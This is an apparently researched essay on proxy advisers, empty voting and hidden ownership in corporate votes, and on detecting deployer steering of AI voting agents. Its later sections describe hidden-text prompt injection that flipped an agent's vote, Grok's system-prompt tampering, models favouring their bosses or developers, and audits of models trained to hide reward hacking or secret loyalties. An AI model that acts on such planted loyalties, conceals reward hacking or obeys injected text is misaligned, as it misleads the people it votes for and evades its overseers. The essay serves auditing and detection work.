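On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the SEC, the antitrust authorities and the Department of Labor to examine proxy advisers. Glass Lewis had already announced that from 2027 it would move away from a single house policy and towards advice based on each client's own views. That should reduce the number of funds that vote the same way because of one document. It will also make influence harder to measure, since there will no longer be one recommendation to compare with the votes. Glass Lewis still used a single house policy during the 2026 season. Its *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) counts 18 recommendations under its "Benchmark Policy" against companies with too few women on their boards.

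In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge ISS's business. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the department wrote the letter assuming ISS would advise only on voting and governance. The department objected that ISS now sells consulting to companies, and it cited the two firms' market share. It did not accuse ISS of breaking the law.

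Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have sued ISS, accusing it of putting environmental and social goals ahead of investors' returns. Missouri followed in November, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it’s secretly pushing ESG agenda*. State laws have done badly in court. Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination* reports that a federal judge blocked a Kansas law that the advisers said made it burdensome to recommend voting against a company's management. A law that burdened only advice against management would have pushed advisers to favour management.

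The dispute most relevant to AI agents is over access to records. In September the SEC asked a federal court to make ISS hand over about four years of its recommendations and votes, client by client. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for September 2026* (2026) reports that ISS had supplied sample reports for three clients and offered the rest only with client names removed. The SEC argues that it needs the names to check whether ISS disclosed its conflicts and voted as its clients had instructed. ISS objects that its clients' voting strategies are confidential and that the demand may be retaliation for its views. ISS (2026) also called the demand unconstitutional and said it covers millions of lines of data. The judge appeared reluctant to block the subpoena at a hearing in October, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

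The SEC has not concluded that ISS did anything wrong. But even a regulator has to see a client's instructions before it can check whether ISS followed them.

On December 2, 2026, the SEC published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* for fund managers. Under this guidance, a manager who hires a proxy adviser should reasonably review how the firm handles conflicts of interest. Managers need not vote at all if the client agrees after full disclosure, which applies in particular to funds that copy a market index. They can also let the fund's investors decide, or use mirror voting, copying how the other shareholders voted. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins urged managers on December 3 to rely less on any single source of advice.

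Mirror voting could instead increase ISS's influence, even if ISS gained no clients. Suppose funds that always follow ISS hold 25% of the votes at a company, index funds that vote independently of ISS hold another 25%, and everyone else ignores ISS. A negative recommendation then moves 25% of the votes. If the index funds switch to mirror voting, the other 75% of the votes determine the result, and the followers' share of these is 25/75, or 33%. If the index funds had also followed ISS before switching, its influence would have fallen from 50% to 33%.

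### Did the advisers lose influence in 2026?

Proxy advisers have lost some important customers. Besides JPMorgan, *Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) names Wells Fargo, which is also moving to an AI-driven platform. Together the two banks manage more than $7 trillion. The switch may not make votes more varied. If many managers build their platforms on the same few language models, their funds may still vote alike.

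Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the advisers' influence in the 2026 season, and general voting figures are a poor substitute. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for shareholders' proposals rose to 27.9%. *The 2026 Proxy Season Quietly Rewired How Shareholder Power Works* (Duman, 2026) reports higher support for executive pay at American companies. In Britain, Glass Lewis counted 10 pay reports that at least 20% of shareholders opposed, down from 20.

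Support for pay plans could have risen because fewer funds followed advice to vote against them, because companies proposed better plans, or because the advisers objected to fewer of them. Support for shareholders' proposals rose as the number of proposals fell, and the ones that disappeared may have been the least popular.

JPMorgan's switch offers a better test. A researcher could compare JPMorgan's votes on proposals where ISS opposed management with those of fund families that still buy the advice, before and after the bank stopped using it. If JPMorgan had been following ISS, it should start to side with management more often than the others do. The bank gave up the recommendations a year before it gave up the research, so the researcher would have to look for two changes.

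### Testing an AI agent the same way

A change of model can help measure how much the model influences an AI agent's votes, much as the cut-off helped measure the influence of ISS's advice. Suppose two groups of agents vote in the same DAO, and each group supported 70% of spending proposals last year. In January, the developer of the first group's model retires it, and the deployers have to move those agents to its successor. Over the next few months, the first group supports 60% of new proposals, while the second group, whose model has not changed, supports 75%.

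A simple comparison of before and after would put the effect of the new model at 10 points. But the second group's votes suggest that the new proposals were more attractive than the old ones, by about 5 points. The first group would probably have reached 75% as well, so the new model lowered its support by 15 points:

(60 − 70) − (75 − 70) = −15.

An outsider could use public votes and the date of the model switch to measure how much the choice of model affects the votes, without seeing any system prompt.

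A change to the system prompt on a known date could serve the same purpose, but it is weaker evidence because the deployer chooses when to make it and may have a particular ballot in mind. Companies could hardly choose their side of ISS's cut-off. Something else, such as a scandal at a supplier that made everyone more cautious, might also cause both the edit and the change in votes. A model retirement date that a developer imposes on all its customers avoids these problems, unless the developer has a stake in the votes.

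Even a large effect would not show that anybody controls the agent. A fund that has followed ISS on every ballot for ten years can still vote differently tomorrow, and ISS cannot stop it. The fund also sees the recommendation before the vote and can ask for the reasons. An AI agent lacks this freedom towards its deployer, which can rewrite its instructions or replace it. But an agent whose mandate tells it to follow ISS may be entirely independent of its deployer. An outsider who saw only that an agent's votes always matched someone else's advice would therefore learn very little about who controls it.

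The cut-off study also measured how much ISS's advice sways votes, not whether ISS was biased. ISS looked more closely at companies whose shareholder returns were below the median, and it gained nothing from a company being just below. Likewise, retiring a model changes how an agent votes without changing what its deployer wants. Steering by the deployer would show up in a different experiment, where the deployer's interests change while the agent's model, prompt and mandate appear to stay the same.

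Suppose an agent's deployer owns Alder, one of two firms bidding to run a DAO's servers, and a court forces the deployer to sell Alder in June. If the agent voted for Alder's bids against its mandate until May, but stopped in July although the bids were much the same, the deployer's interest was probably affecting the votes. An outsider could run this test only if they knew that the deployer had owned Alder.

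## What if the voter's real economic interest is hidden?

Finding out what a voter owns is hard even with company shares, where the law requires public filings. An investor can hold 10 million votes and not care whether the share price rises, or even hope it falls. Such an investor takes no orders and nobody else can cast its votes, but it may vote for reasons other shareholders cannot see.

Most companies give one vote per share. The usual justification is that shareholders will vote to make the company more valuable because they own part of it, and that those who own more have more reason to vote carefully. *The New Vote Buying*, by the law professors Hu and Black (2006), argued that modern finance had undermined this premise. Hedge funds in particular had found ways to separate a share's vote from its gains and losses. An investor with more votes than economic interest engages in empty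 voting. An investor with an economic interest that disclosure rules don't reveal has hidden ownership, and can often turn it into votes when needed. *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II* (Hu and Black, 2008) listed more than 80 examples of these and related practices in over 20 countries, up from 21 examples two years earlier.

### Ten million votes and no risk

In *Financial Innovation and Governance Mechanisms* (2015), Hu calculates a voter's real economic interest by first combining the investor's shares with any contracts whose value depends on the share price. An investor with 1,000,000 shares, and enough options to offset the risk on 800,000 of them, has the economic equivalent of 200,000 shares but still has 1,000,000 votes. Hu then adds other assets that the vote would affect, such as shares in another company that the company holding the vote wants to buy.

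Suppose Cedar, a company with 100 million shares, proposes to buy Dogwood, which has 50 million. Dogwood's shares trade at $15 and are worth no more than that to Cedar, but Cedar offers $20 a share in cash. It would overpay by $250 million, or $2.50 for each Cedar share. A fund owns 10 million Cedar shares, and under a contract with the fund, a bank covers any fall in their price and collects any rise. The fund also owns 4 million Dogwood shares.

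| Investor with 10 million Cedar votes | Cedar shares | Contract with the bank | Dogwood shares | Total if the merger goes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns only Cedar | −$25 million | none | none | −$25 million |
| Owns both, without the contract | −$25 million | none | +$20 million | −$5 million |
| Owns both, with the contract | −$25 million | +$25 million | +$20 million | +$20 million |

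The Dogwood shares alone would not give the fund a reason to support the merger. With the contract, the fund gains $20 million from a deal that costs Cedar's other shareholders $225 million.

If the contract covered 12 million shares instead of 10 million, the fund would make $5 million from the fall in Cedar's price even if it owned no Dogwood shares. Hu calls this negative economic ownership and considers it the one clearly harmful kind of empty voting, because the voter profits by making the company less valuable.

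Hu and Black describe a dispute from 2006 that resembles the example. M-Flex, an American company, offered to buy MFS, a Singaporean company. The offer needed support from a majority of M-Flex's minority shareholders, and a special committee at M-Flex recommended that they vote against it. According to M-Flex, the hedge fund Stark held at least 48% of the minority's shares, had hedged most or all of the risk, and owned a large stake in MFS. M-Flex sued its majority shareholder, another company, to make it vote no. The deal ended when the majority shareholder's own shareholders voted against it.

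### Perry Capital and the Mylan merger

In July 2004, Mylan, a maker of generic drugs, agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals. King's shareholders would receive 0.9 of a Mylan share for each King share, worth 61% more than King's market price. The shareholders of both companies had to approve the deal. The SEC's *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009) describes how Perry, an investment firm, acquired almost 10% of Mylan's votes with no economic stake in Mylan.

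Perry already owned about 4.3 million King shares, with a paper loss of $20.4 million. After the announcement, it turned them into a bet on the merger by selling borrowed Mylan shares. At a Mylan price of $18.50, for example, 0.9 of a share was worth $16.65. King traded for less than that because the merger might fail. If King's price was $11.46, an investor could buy one King share, sell 0.9 of a borrowed Mylan share, and keep the $5.19 difference if the merger went through, whatever happened to Mylan's price.

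In September an activist investor disclosed a 6.8% stake in Mylan and announced that he opposed the merger. Within ten days, as his stake grew to 8.9%, the difference widened from $3.26 to $5.19. Perry began to look for votes to counter the investor's.

Perry bought 26.6 million Mylan shares, worth about $492 million. For 21 million of them, two banks agreed to cover any fall in the price, and Perry agreed to pay them any rise. Perry had already sold borrowed Mylan shares, which offset the other 5.6 million. After the interest it earned, Perry paid $5.76 million for the arrangement, or about 22 cents for the vote on each $18.50 share.

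Perry took care to hide the purchases. An employee asked a broker "what is the most discreet way to print this", where "print" means to report a trade. The banks sold Perry the shares abroad or after hours, so the trades would not appear in public data. On many days, these purchases exceeded all the reported trading in Mylan.

The secrecy also increased Perry's possible profit. If other investors had known about its votes, they would have thought the merger more likely, and the price difference would have narrowed. Perry kept adding to its bet while the difference was wide. By November 11 it stood to make a net $21.3 million on its King position if the merger went through.

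American law requires investors to file a public report when they acquire more than 5% of a company's voting shares. Perry had passed 5% by September 24, 16 days after it began buying, but did not file until November 29, a week after a news article speculated about its position. It had relied on an exception for shares bought in the ordinary course of business. Neither of the two lawyers it first consulted had specifically considered whether buying shares for their votes qualified.

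The merger collapsed for other reasons, after King announced that it would have to correct its past earnings. In 2009 Perry paid a $150,000 penalty for filing its report late, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that filing on time would have prevented Perry from voting all 26.6 million shares.

### Borrowing a vote for a day

Investors can also borrow votes for almost nothing. A company sets a record date, and whoever owns a share on that date may vote it at the meeting, which in the United States is often weeks later. Someone who borrows a share over the record date becomes its legal owner and gets the vote, then returns the share the next day. The lender bears the share's gains and losses throughout.

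In *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (2007), Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues looked for evidence that investors borrow shares for their votes. They used records of about 250,000 loans from November 1998 to October 1999 at a large American custodian bank, which holds and lends shares for big investors. They compared lending on 6,764 record dates, which determine who can vote, with lending on the ten trading days before and after. The bank normally had an average of 0.22% of a company's shares out on loan, but this rose to 0.275% on record dates, an increase far too large to be chance. Most borrowers sell the shares to bet on a fall in the price, but they have no special reason to do this on a record date. The researchers therefore attribute the increase to people who wanted the votes.

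These borrowers paid almost nothing extra. Across 2,318 record dates with usable prices, the annual cost of borrowing was 0.0064 percentage points higher than on other days, a difference that was not statistically significant. That adds less than 30 cents to the cost of borrowing $1 million in shares for one day. The full cost of such a loan averaged about $8, which would buy the use of 50,000 votes if the shares were priced at $20 each.

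Christoffersen and colleagues offer a benign explanation for the low price. Lenders who knew how they wanted to vote would keep their votes or charge for them, so perhaps these lenders don't know, and are content to let the votes pass to people who have studied the company and want it to do well. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Lending rose more at companies where investors seemed to be unequally informed and at companies that had performed poorly. Higher lending was also associated with more support for shareholders' proposals and more opposition to management's. In Britain, lending was lower when there was a warning that a pay proposal broke governance guidelines, as one would expect if lenders learned from the warning how to vote.

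But the low price could also mean that many lenders ignore their votes. The paper cites a survey in which 70% of large investors said they rarely or never recalled shares just to vote them. Lenders generally do not choose borrowers for their views on the company, so a vote can pass as easily to someone in Perry's position as to a well-informed critic of management. The researchers could not see how the borrowers voted, only that the results tended to go against management where lending was high, and a borrower can oppose management without wanting the company to do well.

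Later research has not settled what a vote is worth. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess concluded that institutions value their votes and use them to influence companies. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) found that share prices fall and trading surges when a share loses its right to the coming vote, especially if the vote is controversial. Christoffersen and colleagues had found no such surge in trading. But Levit (2026) notes in *The Voting Premium* that recent studies of lending fees and record-date prices tend to find that votes are worth very little. Both can be true if most votes are worth nothing but a few contested ones are worth a lot. An average price near zero would then be a poor guide to the value of the votes someone might want to capture.

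### Hidden ownership at CSX

TCI, a London hedge fund, did the reverse of what Perry had done. It built up a large economic interest in CSX, one of the biggest American railways, at first without owning any shares. Kaplan explains how in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2008).

TCI used total return swaps, contracts that copy the gains and losses of owning a share. Suppose a fund signs a swap with a bank on 1 million shares at $40. If the price rises to $45, the bank owes the fund $5 million, and if it falls to $35, the fund owes the bank $5 million. The fund also pays the bank interest, as if it had borrowed the money to buy the shares. To protect itself against a rise, the bank normally buys 1 million real shares. The bank then holds the formal votes, even though only the fund has an economic stake in how the company does.

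By mid-February 2007, TCI had swaps on 13.6% of CSX. It had spread them over eight banks so that no bank would need to own more than 5% of the railway and report the stake. Kaplan accepted testimony that a TCI partner had told CSX the swaps could become shares at any time, although the partner denied it. Hu and Black call ownership "morphable" when a fund can end a swap and buy the shares that the bank no longer needs.

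TCI wanted changes at CSX, and later that year it prepared to fight for seats on the board. It moved swaps covering about 9% of CSX to Citigroup and Deutsche Bank, the bank from the Hewlett-Packard case. TCI's head, Christopher Hohn, acknowledged discussing whether choosing these banks might help with the votes on the CSX shares they held.

Some banks refuse to cast such votes, some may follow the client's wishes, and others say they decide for themselves. But Kaplan pointed out that even a bank that decides for itself knows that future business may depend on voting the way the client wants. A client might therefore get the bank's votes without asking for them, and those votes would have independence of custody and instruction but not of interest.

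Kaplan ruled that TCI had used the swaps to evade the 5% reporting rule, so it legally counted as the owner of the banks' matching shares. He also found that TCI and another hedge fund, 3G, had worked together for months before they disclosed it. But earlier decisions did not allow him to bar the funds from voting. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), agreed that the funds could vote, because the other shareholders had enough time to consider the late disclosures. Its three judges disagreed about when a swap makes an investor the owner of the bank's shares, and left the question open.

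### Can empty voting do any good?

TCI kept its stake secret, but it wanted CSX's share price to rise, as most other shareholders presumably did. Separating votes from shares can help such investors. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a badly run company. If it spends $3 million on a campaign that makes the company $200 million more valuable, it gains only $2 million from its shares, so it loses $1 million while the other shareholders benefit. It may not try unless it can improve its chances by getting extra votes cheaply. Hu gives a version of this argument and would restrict voting rights only for investors with a negative economic interest.

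However, checking that a voter has some positive stake in the company is not enough. In the Cedar example, a fund with 10 million votes and the economic equivalent of 1 million Cedar shares would lose $2.5 million on Cedar if the merger went through. It would still vote yes, because it would gain $20 million on Dogwood.

Lee, in *Empty Voting* (2007), considers the practice less dangerous than its critics fear. He argues that Delaware's courts could deal with the worst cases under the law on vote buying, because buying a share and selling off the risk should be treated the same as buying a bare vote. Hu and Black doubt that this law applies, because both transactions are normal in the market and nobody sells a vote. The later EMAK decision considered who held the economic interest in the shares, and Hu takes this as a sign that Delaware's Supreme Court would look at derivatives in the same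 way. But a court can act only if somebody notices the arrangement, and Lee counts detection among the remaining problems.

### What investors must disclose

The 5% report is still the main American disclosure requirement for large stakes. In 2023 the SEC shortened the deadline from ten days to five business days for investors who may seek to influence a company. This would have moved Perry's deadline only from October 3, 2004, to October 1. The full report must also describe the investor's contracts tied to the company's shares, so it should reveal a hedge like Perry's.

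Since 2024, mutual funds' annual voting reports have also shown how many shares each fund voted and how many it had lent out and not recalled. For example, a report might show that a fund gave up 2 million votes on a merger, but not who borrowed the shares or what the borrower did with them.

Many interests can still go unreported under these rules. An investor with 4% of the votes and no economic stake does not have to file the 5% report, although 4% can decide a close contest. An investor who holds only swaps may not have to file either, depending on the answer to the question that the appeals court left open. A stake in the other company in a merger can also go unreported. Perry wanted votes in Mylan because it held shares in King, but that holding never exceeded about 3.5% of King, too little to require a 5% report.

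Even a disclosed holding can mislead. On November 12, 2004, more than two weeks before its late report, Perry listed 16.9 million Mylan shares in a routine filing that covered its holdings in 216 companies. Anyone who noticed the Mylan entry would probably have assumed Perry was an ordinary investor who wanted Mylan to prosper. Hu and Black have proposed that investors report their votes and their economic interest together, including negative interests and borrowed shares.

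### Ordinary funds with mixed interests

Perry and TCI set out to separate votes from economic interest. In *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, Hu and Hamermesh (2024) argue that the same mismatch now often arises at mainstream institutions without anyone planning it. They point to the enormous size of some asset managers, the growth of index funds, and investment policies that pursue environmental or social goals at the expense of share value.

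An index fund can have a mixed interest simply because it owns shares in so many companies. Suppose one owns 8% of Cedar and 8% of Dogwood. If Cedar overpays for Dogwood by $250 million, the fund loses $20 million on its Cedar shares and gains $20 million on its Dogwood shares. It has no financial reason to care about the price, even though it is one of Cedar's largest shareholders.

This creates a problem for Delaware's courts, which give weight to a shareholder vote on a disputed deal only if the voters were informed and disinterested. Hu and Hamermesh think it is nearly impossible to establish whether most large institutions are disinterested. Even for the most transparent ones, they call the gap between the available and necessary data "stunning", and they do not think subpoenas can close it. They propose that courts presume an institution is disinterested, but let challengers rebut this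 with public information about its holdings. If the institution's interests could have affected its vote or the result, the court would then examine the evidence in full. This seems workable for index funds, whose holdings are mostly public, but less effective against a hidden hedge, because the challenger would have no public information to start from.

### An agent that owns nothing

An AI agent normally has no money of its own at stake in its votes. Hu and Black made a similar point about proxy advisers, which influence many votes without owning the shares, but only as long as their clients let them. Event Horizon's agents, which voted with tokens borrowed from Arbitrum DAO, were close to textbook empty voters, although the DAO knew about the loan.

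The case for one share, one vote relies on self-interest to keep voters careful. An agent that owns nothing has no such interest, though it may still vote well. Its votes depend on its model, its mandate and whatever its deployer does to it, so an observer needs to know the deployer's interests rather than the agent's.

Suppose a deployer runs an agent that votes with 5 million tokens on behalf of a DAO's members. If a proposal to hire an expensive supplier passes, the token's price will fall by 20 cents. The deployer owns 500,000 tokens, in an account that everyone knows is its own. It has also sold 800,000 borrowed tokens on a private exchange, and it has a consulting contract that will pay $150,000 if the DAO hires the supplier.

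| The deployer's position | Gain or loss if the proposal passes | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens in a known account | −$100,000 | Yes |
| 800,000 borrowed tokens, already sold | +$160,000 | No |
| Contract with the supplier | +$150,000 | No |
| Total | +$210,000 | |

An outsider who saw only the tokens would conclude that the deployer wanted the proposal to fail. In a test like the one with 200 votes, the outsider would then look for steering toward no, and could mistake a steered yes for an honest vote.

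To tell whether a deployer steered its agent's votes to suit its positions, an outsider would also need to know whether the deployer took those positions before or after it learned how the agent would vote. A deployer can often learn this before anyone else, just as Perry knew about its own Mylan votes while the market did not. It could then buy or sell tokens before the vote became public, and its positions would match the agent's votes even if it had never steered the agent.

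## Can testing the agent reveal steering?

Someone who can question the agent directly, such as an auditor or a principal deciding whether to use it, can write test ballots instead of waiting for a revealing one to appear in the voting record. They can ask about the same contract twice, once when the deployer would gain and once when it wouldn't. Such tests can find a consistent bias, especially if the tester already knows whom it would favour. They are much less useful against a deployer that steers the agent rarely or waits until the test is over.

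### How a paired test works

In the earlier example, a DAO's agent must hire the cheapest qualified bidder to run the DAO's servers, and the agent's deployer owns Alder, one of the bidders. The tester writes a ballot on hiring Alder and makes the decision close by having Alder submit the cheapest bid but leave one part of the specification unclear. A second ballot is identical except that the bid comes from Elm, a firm in which the deployer has no stake. The tester cannot change what the deployer wants, but switching the bidder changes whether a yes vote would help the deployer get it.

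Because the agent's answers can vary from run to run, a single vote on each ballot shows very little. The tester runs each ballot 40 times, starting a fresh session each time so the agent doesn't remember its earlier answers. Suppose the agent votes yes on Elm in 12 runs (30%) and on Alder in 26 (65%). If the name made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests. With 40 runs of each ballot, chance can easily produce gaps of up to about 20 points, so a gap of 10 points would mean little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the tester would need about 1,400 runs of each ballot.

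Even a large gap can have an innocent cause. Alder may have a better reputation than Elm, and the model's training data may reflect that. The tester can check this by giving both ballots to a second agent with the same model and mandate but a different deployer. If the second agent favours Alder by 25 points and the first by 35, the deployer's interest accounts for at most about 10 of the first agent's 35 points.

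*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) used a similar design to study investment advice. Eight language models advised an invented company on how much to spend on, for example, a research programme. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $40,000 above this target in half the trials and $30,000 below it in the rest, where cutting the spending could save the bonus. The system prompt told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and always told it to be objective. Each model completed 40 trials of each combination.

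When the bonus was at stake, the models that reported to the chief executive cut an additional 8.1% of the budget on average. Those that reported to the auditor also cut an additional 4.3%, perhaps because any adviser might worry about a missed target. So and Imas attribute the difference of 3.8 points to loyalty, but it is only weakly significant (p = 0.065). A follow-up experiment gives better evidence. The models always reported to the chief executive, but in some trials the bonus went to another executive. The cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it went to the other executive.

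Nobody had told the models to favour their boss, and three of the eight showed no clear tendency to do so. A voting agent that knows who runs it might also lean towards its deployer without any steering. A paired test can show that a vote lacks independence of interest or judgement, but it can't show whether the bias came from a secret instruction. The principal gets a biased vote either way, but the cause matters to a deployer accused of tampering. It also affects the remedy. When So and Imas added an explicit instruction that the bonus must not influence the advice, the effect of the bonus fell from 9.7 points to 1.9.

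Models can favour their developers too. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, gave coding agents a file of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from an Anthropic model than to those labelled as coming from an OpenAI model. OpenAI's Codex showed the opposite bias on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

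Some of these biases are too small to see in any one answer. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers more favourably, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear favouritism. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the most extreme favouritism possible), the first four companies' models scored between 0.04 (OpenAI) and 0.15 (xAI). A voting agent with a similarly small bias would rarely get a clear-cut vote wrong, but the bias could tip a close one.

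### Steering on one ballot in a hundred

Suppose the deployer steers 1% of ballots. The chance that a random ballot is unaffected is 0.99, and the chance that n random ballots are all unaffected is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one steered ballot, the tester needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which gives n = 299, or about 300 ballots. If the deployer steers one ballot in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000.

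The tester must also recognise the steered ballot. Testing 300 pairs with 40 runs of each version takes 24,000 runs. If the tester flags every pair whose gap in yes votes would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, an honest agent will produce about 15 false alarms. A threshold of one in 10,000 would almost eliminate false alarms, but a gap between 12 and 26 yes votes would no longer be flagged. A blunt instruction to vote yes would still be flagged, because it might raise the yes votes from two out of 40 to all 40.

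The calculation works only if the test ballots resemble the real ones. The 1% of votes that a deployer steers probably aren't a random sample. If it steers only votes on contracts worth over $1 million, and all 300 test ballots concern smaller sums, the tester won't detect the steering. A tester who knows the deployer's interests can be far more likely to detect steering, even with far fewer ballots. If the deployer steers half of all votes on large contracts with Alder, five test ballots about such contracts have a 97% chance of including a steered one.

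### Small changes in wording

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes building two voting agents and trying to mislead them. He wrote a system prompt based on ISS's principles so that one agent would imitate ISS, then gave that agent 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, it agreed with ISS on over 90% of them, or at least 32. Because the sample is small, 32 out of 35 is consistent with a long-run agreement rate of about 78% to 97%.

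The rate shifted noticeably when Hall made small changes to the prompt, such as emphasising long-term shareholder value in one version and accountability to stakeholders in another. This makes steering easy. A deployer that owns the firm with the longest record can add a sentence about the importance of reliability, which few principals would object to, instead of writing "vote yes on Alder".

Changes to a proposal can also flip a vote. Hall's other agent, a personal delegate, first recommended voting against a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks. It switched to yes after Hall added text, hidden from human readers but visible to a model, falsely claiming that large investors and both proxy advisers supported the proposal. The ISS imitator was harder to persuade, but it changed its vote on a Disney proposal after Hall added a visible section about investors' support. Hall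 searched for changes that worked, and found that models often recognise hidden text as an attack, so these examples don't show how often such attempts succeed.

Anyone who writes a proposal can word it to sway an agent, so a strange vote may be due to the proposal's author rather than the deployer. A deployer that knows which phrases sway its agent can also submit a proposal that uses them. The agent could then meet the formal condition for independent judgement, which holds the ballot constant, even though the deployer had in effect chosen the vote.

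An agent that reacts to harmless changes in wording is also harder to test. Suppose such changes shift its chance of voting yes with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The gap between two differently worded ballots then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, even if the deployer has no influence. Running the same two ballots thousands of times doesn't help, because the wording stays the same, so the tester needs more pairs of ballots. With 25 pairs, the standard error of the average gap is 14/√25 = 2.8 points, so an average gap of more than about 6 points would be hard to explain by wording. Changing only the supplier's name reduces the problem, but the agent may react to the name as well.

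### What the agent can read

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the final week before Japan's general election in February 2026. Its 36,300 queries asked which of eleven parties an invented voter should choose, varying the voter's gender, region and opinion on one policy issue. Left-leaning opinions made all five models much more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. If the voter opposed amending the constitution, for example, the party's share of recommendations rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though other left-wing parties also opposed amending it.

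Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to everyone, while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, party websites were the most cited type of source, and the Communist Party's was the main one. The models often classified party websites as news media.

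Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to this, but it seems to be only part of the explanation. When Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment in March without web search, the effect became much weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. In the newer GPT-5.4, left-leaning opinions raised the party's share by 56 points with web search and 60 points without it. The models may have learned the association in training, possibly from the same open website.

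The study also compared two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could search posts on X as well as the web. Access to X changed each party's share of recommendations by less than 2 points. Access to a source may therefore change an agent's advice a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model and the source.

A deployer that selects its agent's documents could steer votes without changing the system prompt. A paired test can miss this steering because the agent reads the same slanted documents for both ballots. To detect it, the tester would have to run one ballot twice, first with the deployer's documents and then with a set that someone else collected.

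### How users noticed changes in Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both develops and deploys Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on X. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed within hours. xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and promised stricter reviews of changes and round-the-clock monitoring.

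A similar case occurred earlier that year. According to Finke and Casper, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a system prompt change concerning sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

The change in May was easy to notice because it was clumsy. If Grok had raised the subject only when people asked about South Africa, users could have mistaken its answers for ordinary model bias.

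In July, users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok displayed its searches, so they could see it search X for Musk's posts before it answered. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, and had looked for the views of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis and published the new wording.

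By this account, nobody had told Grok to consult Musk, so reading the system prompt beforehand would not have revealed that it did. Finke and Casper later included a blog post about the episode among their news stories. In one unusually favourable answer, a newer Grok model called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" and advised the user not to change their dealings with xAI.

Grok gives a huge number of public answers, and in July it also showed its searches. A voting agent that publishes two votes a month and no record of its searches would give people much less to check for signs of steering.

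### Looking for a planted loyalty

A developer, or a deployer that trains the model further, can also build a bias into the model itself, so that it doesn't appear in any prompt. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates threats from company insiders as "moderately likely" and adds that executives at leading AI companies may be tempted to give very powerful models secret loyalties.

Researchers study how to find such loyalties by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking others to find it. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal this. Three teams found the hidden objective, a result that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports. They had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The fourth team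 could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Only one team had such limited access, so the result is weak evidence that access made the difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead of human teams, so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

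At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The most successful tool used another model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to complete, and raised the success rate to 58%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the text-completion tool. The success rate also depended on how the researchers planted and hid the behaviour. It averaged 22% across all tools for the hardest type of model.

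These figures don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model with no hidden behaviour, because all 56 models had one. The investigator had to make ten guesses every time, so it would presumably have made ten wrong guesses about a model with nothing to find. An auditor of a voting agent would need a way to confirm a guess, such as a paired test.

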